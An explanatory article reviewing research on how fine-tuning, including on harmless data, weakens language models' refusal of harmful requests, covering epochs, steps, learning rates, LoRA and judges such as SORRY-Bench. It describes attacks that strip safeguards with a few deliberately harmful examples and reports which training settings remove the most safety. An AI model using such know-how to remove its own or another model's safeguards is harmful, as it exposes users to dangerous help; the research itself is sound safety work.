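# One Epoch or Several: How the Amount of Fine-Tuning Affects a Language Model's Safety

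## What an epoch is and how a loss of safety is measured

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies and individual developers use it to fit a general model to a particular job, such as answering customers in a house style or solving school mathematics problems. It can also unintentionally cause a model that used to refuse harmful requests to answer them, even when the fine-tuning data is harmless.

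Published experiments disagree about how this effect develops as training goes on, partly because most studies measure training in epochs. An epoch is one full pass through the fine-tuning dataset, which can involve anywhere from a single adjustment of the model to several thousand, depending on the experiment.

### Safety training and what comes after it

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain the model on a large amount of text, which teaches it to continue a passage but not to behave like an assistant. Post-training follows. In instruction tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Safety training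 is the part of post-training that uses such examples and preferences to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so that someone who asks for a racist tweet gets an apology instead. Researchers call a model trained this way "aligned".

The tendency to refuse sits in the same weights as everything else the model can do, and fine-tuning changes those weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of fine-tuning as

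minimise over Δθ: −Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the aligned model's weights, and Δθ is the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Each example i has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions at the start of the conversation), a user message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. The expression gets smaller as the model assigns the target answers a higher probability. The sum includes only the fine-tuning examples, so if a change in the weights makes those answers more likely and also makes refusals rarer, the sum reflects only the first effect. The value of Δθ at the end of training is called the parameter drift.

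Benign fine-tuning means fine-tuning on data that contains nothing harmful and is not meant to weaken safeguards. Two public datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, recur in these experiments. Alpaca has about 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model, and Dolly has roughly 15,000 entries written by employees of the software company Databricks. To imitate a developer who takes no special precautions, Qi and colleagues searched both datasets for safety-related phrases and removed 1,902 examples from Alpaca, leaving about 50,000, and 387 from Dolly, leaving 14,624. Later studies have reused their versions.

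### Epochs, batches and steps

The computer adjusts the weights after each small group of examples, rather than once per pass through the dataset. For each group, it works out whether raising or lowering each weight would make the wanted answers more likely, then changes all the weights slightly in those directions. Each update is called a step, and the number of examples used for it is the batch size. The learning rate sets how far the weights move in one step. With Adam, the update method that most of these experiments use in some version, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. At a common learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, that is about 0.00002 per step.

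The number of steps follows from three quantities that most papers report:

steps = epochs × examples / batch size

Some real runs show how little we can learn from the epoch count alone. Besides their work with harmless data, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten conversations they had written to make the model obedient. They used batches of ten, so the whole dataset fitted into one batch and ten epochs took ten steps. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained on the cleaned Dolly set and on an equally large sample of Alpaca, in batches of 64. The step counts below come from the formula.

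| Run | Examples | Batch size | Epochs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, obedience examples | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Qi and colleagues, obedience examples | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qi and colleagues, Dolly | 14,624 | 128 | 1 | about 115 |
| Fraser and colleagues, Dolly or Alpaca sample | 14,624 | 64 | 1 | about 229 |
| Qi and colleagues, Alpaca | about 50,000 | 128 | 1 | about 390 |
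| Fraser and colleagues, Dolly or Alpaca sample | 14,624 | 64 | 5 | about 1,145 |
| Qi and colleagues, Alpaca in small batches | about 50,000 | 16 | 1 | about 3,130 |

Within a single paper, then, "one epoch" can mean anything from 1 step to more than 3,000. Ten epochs on the obedience examples take about one fortieth as many steps as one epoch on Alpaca at the usual batch size. Two studies can also train for one epoch on the same 14,624 Dolly examples, with one taking twice as many steps as the other only because its batch size is half as large.

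Steps are a better unit than epochs, but they don't account for learning rate or batch size. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a rough upper limit on how much any one weight can change. This limit is about 0.008 for the Alpaca run of 390 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵, and 0.0005 for the ten-step run at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Weights actually change less than this because successive batches push them in different directions. A smaller batch also gives a noisier estimate of the right direction, so 3,130 steps on 16 examples each are not simply eight times as much training as 390 steps on 128 examples each.

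The length of the examples matters too. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of multiple-choice science questions with single-token answers and a sample of Alpaca with answers averaging 676 tokens. A training step on a batch of the science questions gives the model far less text to imitate than a step on a batch from Alpaca.

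An epoch count also shows how many times the model has trained on each example, which a step count alone does not. Every example is new to the model in the first epoch. From the second epoch on, it trains on the same answers again and can begin to memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. Five epochs on 10,000 examples and one epoch on 50,000 take the same number of steps at the same batch size, but there is no reason to expect them to produce the same model.

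A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. Fraser and colleagues saved one after each of their five epochs, which let them test the same run at five stages. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights, so Fraser and colleagues trained every combination of model and dataset five times.

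### LoRA

The formula for fine-tuning leaves open which weights may change. In full fine-tuning all of them do, which demands a great deal of memory. Much recent work uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. For a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned model uses

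W' = W + (alpha/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA is therefore the same size as W, but B and A contain far fewer numbers because the rank r is small, often between 4 and 64. For example, a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size that Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights. At rank 4, B and A together hold 98,304. By adapting only some of GPT-3's matrices in this way, Hu and colleagues shrank the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

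The factor alpha/r is the LoRA scaling ratio, which multiplies the trained matrices before they are added to the original weights. It affects how hard a model is trained because, as Hu and colleagues observe, changing alpha under Adam is roughly the same as changing the learning rate. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small current models on 1,000 harmless examples for one epoch, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a scaling ratio of 8. They therefore give the product, 4 × 10⁻⁴, as the approximate "effective" learning rate. The stated learning rate alone makes the training look much gentler than it was.

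Raising alpha is only approximately equivalent to raising the learning rate. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, works out which combinations of LoRA settings lead to identical training under an idealised Adam. Its analysis implies that raising alpha eightfold has the same effect as raising B's learning rate eightfold while leaving A's unchanged, whereas raising the learning rate itself increases both.

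In LoRA, A begins with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model is initially identical to the aligned model. Changes to A have almost no effect on the model's behavior while B is tiny, but they have more effect as B grows. Thinking Machines infers from this that the effective learning rate rises during the run, so an early step changes the model less than a later one even when the learning rate is set to a constant.

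For these reasons, learning rates do not carry over between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Across 14 models, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in runs of under about 100 steps. Qi and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, and Fraser and colleagues used the same rate with LoRA. If the tenfold rule holds for their models, the two groups trained at quite different strengths despite using the same learning rate. How the best rate depends on LoRA's rank is less settled. Thinking Machines found it nearly constant from rank 4 to rank 512, while *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* starts from the observation that it changes with the size of the added matrices.

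### Requests, answers and a judge

To measure safety, researchers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and have a judge label each answer as a failure or not. They do this before and after fine-tuning, and the loss of safety is the difference between the two failure rates. The result depends heavily on which requests they choose and what the judge counts as a failure.

Several of the newer studies use SORRY-Bench, a list of unsafe requests that Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SORRY-Bench*. They built it after sorting the requests in ten earlier lists by topic and finding many about fraud but few about self-harm. The new list has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories that range from terrorism and harassment to fake news and unqualified legal advice. An answer counts as compliance if it contains "substantial content that directly assists with the given unsafe instruction",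 even if it opens with a warning. An answer that begins "Sure, here is my response" but gives no help does not count. The compliance rate is the share of requests that the model fulfils.

Reading 440 answers for each of several hundred models would take people too long, so a judge model labels them. Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 answers by hand, fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on 2,640 of them, and tested it on the other 4,400. They measured its agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance alone. The correction matters because people had labelled 69.6% of the answers as refusals, so a judge that called every answer a refusal would match them about 70% of the time. The fine-tuned Mistral judge reached a kappa of 0.81, slightly above the 0.789 of GPT-4o, a much larger model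 that was not fine-tuned for the task. If the judge assigns the two labels in about the same proportions as people do, a kappa of 0.81 means that it matches them on about 92% of answers. That leaves about 35 wrong labels in a list of 440, though errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total.

A compliance rate means little without the same model's rate before fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models in 2024. Without any further fine-tuning, Claude 2 complied with fewer than 10% of the requests, GPT-4o with 30% and one Mistral model with 67%. Some of this variation reflects policy, since most developers let their models give legal advice. Newer small models vary just as widely before fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues measured 30.2% for Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT and 83.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, so fine-tuning could raise the Qwen model's rate by at most 16.8 percentage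 points.

### Refusing and answering safely

Complying with a dangerous request doesn't always produce a harmful answer. A model can decline, explain the risks in general terms and point to help without giving usable information, or comply weakly. Fraser and colleagues describe a request for hateful text that two fine-tuned models both fulfilled, according to the SORRY-Bench judge, though the Llama model's answer was essentially harmless and the Mistral model's was highly toxic.

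Other judges score harm directly. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 against the companies' policies. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, which GPT-4 was told to give only when the model fully carried out the request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured both compliance and harmfulness on the same answers, using the SORRY-Bench judge for compliance and Meta's Llama Guard 3 for harmfulness. Compliance was generally higher, because some answers were safe without being refusals. The choice of judge can therefore determine whether more training appears to make a model safer or less safe. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs on Alpaca, while compliance rose overall.

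Older work often searched answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" instead of using a judge model, and counted any answer without one as harmful. Keyword matching is free, but it can mark harmless answers as harmful and harmful answers as safe. In one case from Qi and colleagues, a user asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, and the model wrote one that found no link. The keyword method marked it as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase. In another case, the model explained how to smuggle drugs onto a flight, and the method marked the answer as safe because it contained the word "illegal". Xie and colleagues found that keyword matching agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.373, less than half that of their trained judge. The GPT-4 judge of Qi and colleagues scored 0.792 when answers were divided only into harmful and harmless, but 0.539 on the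 full five-point scale.

Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe answer, but each study defines "unsafe" for itself. Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca. On their own 330 requests, the GPT-4 judge gave the model a harmfulness rate of 31.8%, while keyword matching gave 44.6%. On AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, keyword matching gave an attack success rate of 20.2%. A difference between 20% in one paper and 45% in another may therefore come from the judges or the lists of requests.

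The score also depends on temperature and on whether the model can still write coherently. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Qi and colleagues tested at zero, while Hawkins and colleagues used SORRY-Bench's default of 0.7, at which the same model can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Training that is too aggressive can cause capability collapse, in which the model no longer gives coherent answers, and judges sometimes misread these answers as unsafe.

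### Two questions about the amount of training

The phrase "the effect of epochs" often covers two separate questions. The first is how little training is enough to weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues found that five steps of training on ten deliberately harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 50%. Harmless data contains no examples of obeying dangerous requests, so the amount of it needed to weaken safeguards has to be measured separately. A single epoch is the natural test because it is the least training that uses the whole dataset.

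The other question is whether the damage grows as training continues. Fraser and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that they disagreed. Harmfulness fell slightly between one and five epochs in the work of Qi and colleagues, but generally rose in a 2024 study by Lyu and colleagues. Answering the question requires checkpoints from the same run, judged in the same way at each stage, and enough seeds to tell a trend from ordinary variation between runs. A single-epoch experiment cannot show whether the damage grows, however many models it covers.

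## One epoch on harmless data: the 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues

The practice of testing benign fine-tuning with a single epoch goes back to Qi and colleagues at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford. They released their paper in October 2023, two months after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Meta was also encouraging developers to fine-tune its openly released Llama-2 models. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the numbers below are mainly of historical interest. They show how the effect was discovered, and a current model might lose more or less of its safety.

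### The setup

Besides two kinds of deliberate attack, the group tested what happens when a customer with no bad intentions fine-tunes on ordinary data. For this they used cleaned versions of the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. Researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by prompting OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write more examples in the style of 175 human-written instructions and answers (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, *Alpaca*, 2023). In a typical example, the instruction is to name the three primary colors and the answer is red, blue and yellow.

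Qi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they had to upload the data to OpenAI, whose service let them set only the number of epochs. They could not set the batch size or learning rate, so there is no way to work out how many steps the GPT-3.5 runs took.

Each dataset comes with a standard system prompt. The group used that prompt during fine-tuning and when testing the model before and after, so that the effect of a different prompt would not be mistaken for a change in safety. Because the prompts differ, the same original model has slightly different starting rates for different datasets.

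### What one epoch did

The rates in this table are harmfulness rates, the share of answers that GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5. The average scores cover all 330 answers.

| Model | Dataset | Rate before | Rate after one epoch | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 1.29 | 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 1.25 | 2.11 |
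| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 1.05 | 1.79 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 1.05 | 1.61 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | 1.05 | 1.95 |

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 fully carried out one of the 330 requests. After one epoch on Alpaca, it carried out about 53. For GPT-3.5, the number rose from about 18 to about 105. LLaVA-Instruct, in the last row, is a set of 80,000 images with instructions. The group used it to turn Llama-2 into a model that also accepts images, then tested that model by pairing each harmful request with an image of random noise.

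The two measures together imply that, after fine-tuning on Alpaca, the answers that did not score 5 averaged about 1.2 for Llama-2 and about 1.3 for GPT-3.5. A score of 1 is a refusal or a change of subject, so the fine-tuned models tended either to refuse outright or to do everything the user asked.

Harmless data did much less damage than harmful data. After five epochs on 100 deliberately harmful examples, the harmfulness rates were 91.8% for GPT-3.5 and 80.0% for Llama-2. After one epoch on Alpaca, the rates were roughly a third as high for GPT-3.5 and a fifth as high for Llama-2.

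In the ICLR 2024 version of their paper, Qi and colleagues also report that the damage was uneven, with benign fine-tuning weakening the models most on malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and tailored financial advice. They suspect that the companies' safety training covered some topics better than others. A test with more questions on those five topics would have produced higher rates from the same models. On the public AdvBench list, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama-2's attack success rate only from 0% to 5.2%, although that test also scored answers by a keyword method instead of the GPT-4 judge.

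The group had removed the safety-related examples from Alpaca beforehand, which also matters. In a separate test, they mixed refusals from another team's safety dataset into the cleaned data and again fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for one epoch. The harmfulness rate was 21.8% with 250 refusals, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, compared with 31.8% without them. Adding 250 refusals to 50,000 examples thus prevented more than a third of the increase in the harmfulness rate, but adding four times as many brought no further improvement, and the rate stayed well above the original 5.5%.

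Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes for the loss. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) later proposed a more specific explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. If a refusal depends on how the answer opens, making the model modestly more likely to open with the requested content could be enough to lose the refusal. Almost every example in Alpaca trains the model in this direction, because its answer begins the task immediately.

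The finding meant that customers could weaken a model's safeguards without knowing it. In the policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) recommended that companies warn customers that the original safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. They gave the example of a developer who adapts a model for a school app and relies on protections that are no longer there.

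### Why they trained for one epoch

Qi and colleagues wanted to copy a careful user who follows the recommended settings, so that nobody could blame the result on reckless training. On training length, they write only that they fine-tuned "for a single epoch by default". For Llama-2, they combined this with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which they describe as the official values. They did not set out to measure how little harmless data it takes to damage a model, although people sometimes read the experiment that way.

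One epoch on Alpaca was light training by the standards of the time. Stanford's published recipe for its own 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model uses the same batch size and learning rate as Qi and colleagues did but runs for three epochs, and its recipe for the 13-billion-parameter model runs for five. Stanford did, however, start from a model with no training as an assistant, which had more to learn than Llama-2-7b-Chat.

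One epoch was probably far more than the minimum needed to do harm. Llama-2's harmfulness rate rose by 11.5 percentage points over about 115 steps on Dolly and by 15.8 over about 390 steps on Alpaca, so Dolly caused nearly three quarters of Alpaca's increase in less than a third of the steps. The datasets differ in both content and size, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. The group also compared different amounts of training on Alpaca, but the shortest run was one full epoch, so the results don't show how the model behaved after 50 or 100 steps.

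### The same epoch with other settings

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca at two learning rates and four batch sizes. This test is the most informative part of the paper on the question of epochs, even though every run lasted one epoch. The step counts below come from the size of the dataset, and the percentages are harmfulness rates.

| Batch size | Steps in one epoch | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
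|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | about 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |
| 64 | about 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 32 | about 1,570 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 16 | about 3,130 | 23.6% | 46.4% |

All eight models saw the same examples exactly once, but the rate was 16.1% (about 53 requests) with the recommended settings and 46.4% (about 153 requests) with the higher learning rate and the smallest batches. The damage from one epoch on Alpaca therefore depends on the training settings, even for one model tested by one judge.

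The learning rate had a more consistent effect than the batch size. Multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16, which takes eight times as many steps, raised the harmfulness rate by a little under half at the lower learning rate and by about a third at the higher one. Most of that increase came with batches of 32 and 16. Going from 128 to 64 doubled the number of steps but, if anything, slightly lowered the harmfulness rate.

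These results also show that steps multiplied by learning rate is an imperfect measure of how intensive a run was. The product is about 0.063 for batches of 16 at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and about 0.020 for batches of 128 at 5 × 10⁻⁵, yet the second run had the higher harmfulness rate, 34.2% against 23.6%. Many small steps can partly cancel out, so the weights may move much less than the maximum the product allows.

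Qi and colleagues suggest that large and unstable updates may move the model further from its original alignment, but they give no measurements of parameter drift to support this. Capability collapse is an unlikely explanation for the high rates. GPT-4 was supposed to give a 5 only to answers that fully carried out the request, so a model producing nonsense would have scored low.

The same test helps with another of the group's comparisons. They also fine-tuned Llama-2 for one epoch on Alpaca with LoRA, LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning, which train small additions to a frozen model. The harmfulness rates were 25.2%, 26.4% and 24.8%, compared with 16.1% for full fine-tuning. Much of this difference seems to have come from the settings. The runs with these three methods used batches of 16, while the full fine-tuning run used batches of 128. Full fine-tuning with batches of 16 gave 23.6%, within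 three points of all of their rates. Even this comparison is rough, because the learning rates also differed, from 10⁻⁴ for LoRA to 10⁻² for the other two.

### Three and five epochs

To see whether more training did more harm, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Alpaca for one, three and five epochs, keeping the other settings the same.

| Model | Measure | Before | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs |
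|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate | 5.5% | 31.8% | 27.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Average score | 1.29 | 2.47 | 2.20 | 2.03 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Harmfulness rate | 0.3% | 16.1% | 16.7% | 13.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Average score | 1.05 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.65 |

GPT-3.5 became less harmful with each increase in epochs. Llama-2 barely changed between one epoch and three, then improved a little by the fifth. Neither came close to its original level of safety. After five epochs, Llama-2 still fully carried out about 43 of the 330 requests, compared with one before fine-tuning.

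For Llama-2, the number of epochs affected the harmfulness rate much less than the learning rate and batch size did. The rate varied by 3.7 points between one and five epochs, but by more than 30 points when the learning rate and batch size changed within a single epoch.

More steps did not reliably mean more harm either. At the same learning rate, five epochs with batches of 128 (about 1,960 steps) ended with a harmfulness rate of 13.0%, while one epoch with batches of 32 (about 1,570 steps) ended with 20.6%. The longer run used each example five times and had larger, less noisy batches. Either difference might explain its lower rate, and the experiment has no run that separates their effects. Qi and colleagues also compared epoch counts only at the recommended settings, and work published in 2025 found that extra epochs have a different effect at a lower learning rate.

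The pattern does not carry over to very small datasets. On a set of ten examples built to change the model's behavior, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate rose from 7.3% after three epochs to 87.3% after ten. Both runs involve very little training. Counting repeats, three epochs cover 30 examples and ten cover 100, while a single epoch on Alpaca covers about 50,000.

### Does overfitting explain the decline?

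Qi and colleagues think the rates stopped rising "likely because overfitting impairs the model's performance in answering harmful responses as well". A model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it gets worse at everything else. On this account, longer training made the models less able to give a harmful answer good enough to score 5, but no more likely to refuse.

Checking this would require a measure of answer quality at each stage. Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench, which rates a model's answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 10. The original model scored 8.00, and the model trained on Alpaca for one epoch scored 6.68, a clear loss of quality at the point where harmfulness was highest. They published no scores for three or five epochs, or for any of their Llama-2 models, so it is unclear whether quality kept falling.

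The group also applied the keyword method to GPT-3.5's answers at each stage, which provides some indirect evidence. This method counts answers without a refusal phrase, regardless of their quality. If the model had only become worse at answering, that count should have stayed about the same while the number of top scores fell.

| GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, out of 330 requests | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs |
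|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without a refusal phrase | 147 | 125 | 123 |
| Answers that GPT-4 scored 5 | 105 | 90 | 76 |

Between one epoch and three, the number of answers without a refusal phrase fell by 22, while the number with top scores fell by 15. This suggests that the model refused more often, which the overfitting account does not predict. Between three epochs and five, the number without a refusal phrase hardly changed, while the number with top scores fell by 14. Here the model seems to have attempted about as many requests but answered them less well, as overfitting would predict, though milder answers would produce the same pattern. Since keyword matching agrees poorly with human judgement, these counts can cast doubt on the overfitting account but can't rule it out.

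Llama-2 shows even less of a decline for overfitting to explain, since its rate did not fall between one epoch and three. The later drop to 13.0% is a difference of about ten requests from the one-epoch result. Qi and colleagues published only one figure for each setting, and the drop may be no larger than the chance variation that Fraser and colleagues later measured by repeating runs with different seeds.

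## One epoch as the main test: 357 models in nine languages

Qi and colleagues found that extra epochs on Alpaca did no further harm, in a comparison that covered two models, one dataset and one set of training settings. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) took this as evidence that the number of epochs "does not appear to materially impact safety performance", so they trained six small models for one epoch each in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*. In 2026 a larger team that included the same three researchers again made one epoch its main test, but it gave a different reason and ran its own comparison with longer training.

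### The 2024 toxicity study

The three researchers wanted to know whether fine-tuning makes models more likely to produce toxic text, a narrower question than whether they obey harmful requests. They took two generations of small models from each of Google, Meta and Microsoft, all already trained as assistants, and fine-tuned them with LoRA on Dolly's 15,000 examples.

Each model replied to 2,400 prompts, with up to 50 tokens per reply and the temperature set to zero. Of these prompts, 2,000 came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection for studying toxic output. Half of those 2,000 were chosen at random, and the other half were rated severely toxic in the collection. The remaining 400 prompts concerned race, gender, age and religion. A hate-speech classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic.

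| Model | Pretrained only | After the developer's assistant training | After one more epoch on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

One epoch of fine-tuning made five of the six models more toxic, and a Bayesian comparison of the scores found a credible difference for those five but not for Llama-2. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the fine-tuning reversed nearly all of the improvement from the developers' training.

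Hawkins and colleagues suggested in 2024 that fine-tuning may change a model's toxicity because the model forgets its safety training or because it picks up patterns from the new data. Forgetting should move toxicity back towards the pretrained rate, while picking up patterns should bring all models to a similar rate as they continue training on the same dataset. Gemma-2B ended well above its pretrained rate, which forgetting alone does not explain. The six models' rates were also closer together after training on Dolly (5.8% to 8.8%) than before (0.6% to 6.3%), as the second explanation predicts. But both predictions are about where the rates eventually settle, which one epoch can't show.

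### How 357 models add up

In their 2026 study, Hawkins and colleagues moved from toxic text to harmful requests and also varied the language of the training data. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 harmless examples in English, modelled on Dolly, and checked by hand that none touched on safety. Gemini then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. All nine versions cover the same content, so differences in results between them should come from the language or the quality of the translation.

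They fine-tuned a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Gemma-3 (1 and 4 billion weights), Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). Each model trained on each language with three seeds, once for one epoch and once for three. The total is

6 models × 9 languages × 3 seeds × 2 epoch settings + 6 + 27 = 357

Of the 357 models, 6 are the original models and 27 are extra runs with gentler training, covering three models, three languages and three seeds. The main one-epoch results come from 162 fine-tuned models. Averaging over seeds gives 54 results, each of which still has some chance variation.

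The paper gives no batch size, so the number of steps in an epoch is unknown. With 1,000 examples, an epoch would take 125 steps with a batch size of 8 and 8 steps with a batch size of 128.

The team tested every fine-tuned model on SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of its training data, which they call the "local" test. They translated the 440 requests with Google Translate, because language models often refused to translate them, and native speakers corrected the translations. A translation model then translated the local answers into English for the SORRY-Bench judge. Reviewers found at least 91% of these answer translations accurate for six languages but only 74% for Irish and Tagalog, so the local results for those two are less reliable.

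### What one epoch did

Gemma-3-1B changed most. Its compliance rate on the English test rose from 30.2% before fine-tuning to 65.5% after one epoch in English, 72.0% after one in Portuguese and 76.8% after one in Hindi. Fine-tuning in every language except Irish produced a large rise on both tests. Irish also had the worst training data. Native speakers checked a tenth of each translated dataset and judged 17% of the Irish sample inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language.

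Both Llama models complied more often on the English test, whatever the training language. The local results were mixed. For Llama-3.2-3B, compliance rose in English, Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi but not in the other languages. In one example from the paper, a user asked Llama-3.2-1B in English for a discreet place in London to commit a murder. The version tuned in English refused in all three runs, while the version tuned in Chinese suggested a location each time.

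Gemma-3-4B shows how much an English test can miss. Tuning it in English barely changed its compliance, and tuning it in other languages generally made it refuse more of the English requests. But compliance rose sharply on the local tests, which used the same language as the tuning. After one epoch in Portuguese, the model complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as the original, whose rate must have been 25% or less. Across all models, the relative rise on the local test was larger than the rise from tuning and testing in English in two thirds of cases. Most models started with lower compliance in other languages than in English, which makes the local changes look larger as ratios than as percentage points.

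By contrast, one epoch lowered Qwen3-0.6B's compliance rate on both tests in every language except Chinese. Before tuning, the model complied with 83.2% of the harmful requests in English. After tuning in Hindi, it complied with 36.5% of them, and its rate in Hindi fell from 42.3% to 4.8%. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was deteriorating, because it also began to comply with fewer harmless requests. If so, the lower rates are not an improvement in safety.

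The other models showed no general collapse after one epoch. Their perplexity on English text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, fell slightly or stayed about the same. Scores on a short version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not consistently rise or fall with harmful compliance. Gemma-3-1B tended to score higher as it became more compliant, while Llama-3.2-1B tended to score lower. Gemma-3-1B also answered harmless requests about as often as before, so its rise in harmful compliance was not just a general increase in answering.

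### Small internal shifts and large changes in safety

The team also looked inside the models for an explanation. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. At each layer, the team averaged the hidden state at the last token over 44 harmful requests, did the same for 44 harmless ones, and took the difference:

v = average hidden state (harmful) − average hidden state (harmless)

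This gives a direction, v, that separates the two kinds of request. Subtracting the original model's v from the fine-tuned model's v shows how far training has moved that separation in the model's internal activity, rather than how much its parameters have changed. The team took this difference from a layer four fifths of the way through each model and reduced it to two numbers with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They call the distance from the original model the displacement.

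In the two Llama models, the smallest displacements went with the largest rises in compliance. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small displacements went with more refusals, and larger ones went with a return towards the original rate. The two smallest models, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, showed no consistent pattern. Training in English produced the largest displacement in five of the six models, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to the original compliance rate.

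Hawkins and colleagues infer that a small shift can disturb the part of the model that separates harmful from harmless requests without rebuilding it. The model would then be uncertain, and its design would determine whether it tends to comply or refuse. This would explain why the same harmless data can push two model families in opposite directions, but the evidence is thin. Each model has only nine training languages, and English is far from the other eight. A single distant point like this, with little change in compliance, could produce much of the correlation. The two retained numbers also leave out 22% to 35% of the variation, and distance does not measure the shift's direction.

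Nor does the finding mean that shorter training is more dangerous. The analysis compares languages, not stages of training.

### The case for stopping after one epoch

If one epoch of training on harmless data makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests, that is enough to show that harmless data can have this effect. The model sees each example only once, so memorising repeated answers can't be the cause. The model is also less likely to have collapsed after one epoch, and a compliance rate is only informative while the model can still answer. Shorter runs also leave more computing time for other comparisons, such as testing nine languages instead of one.

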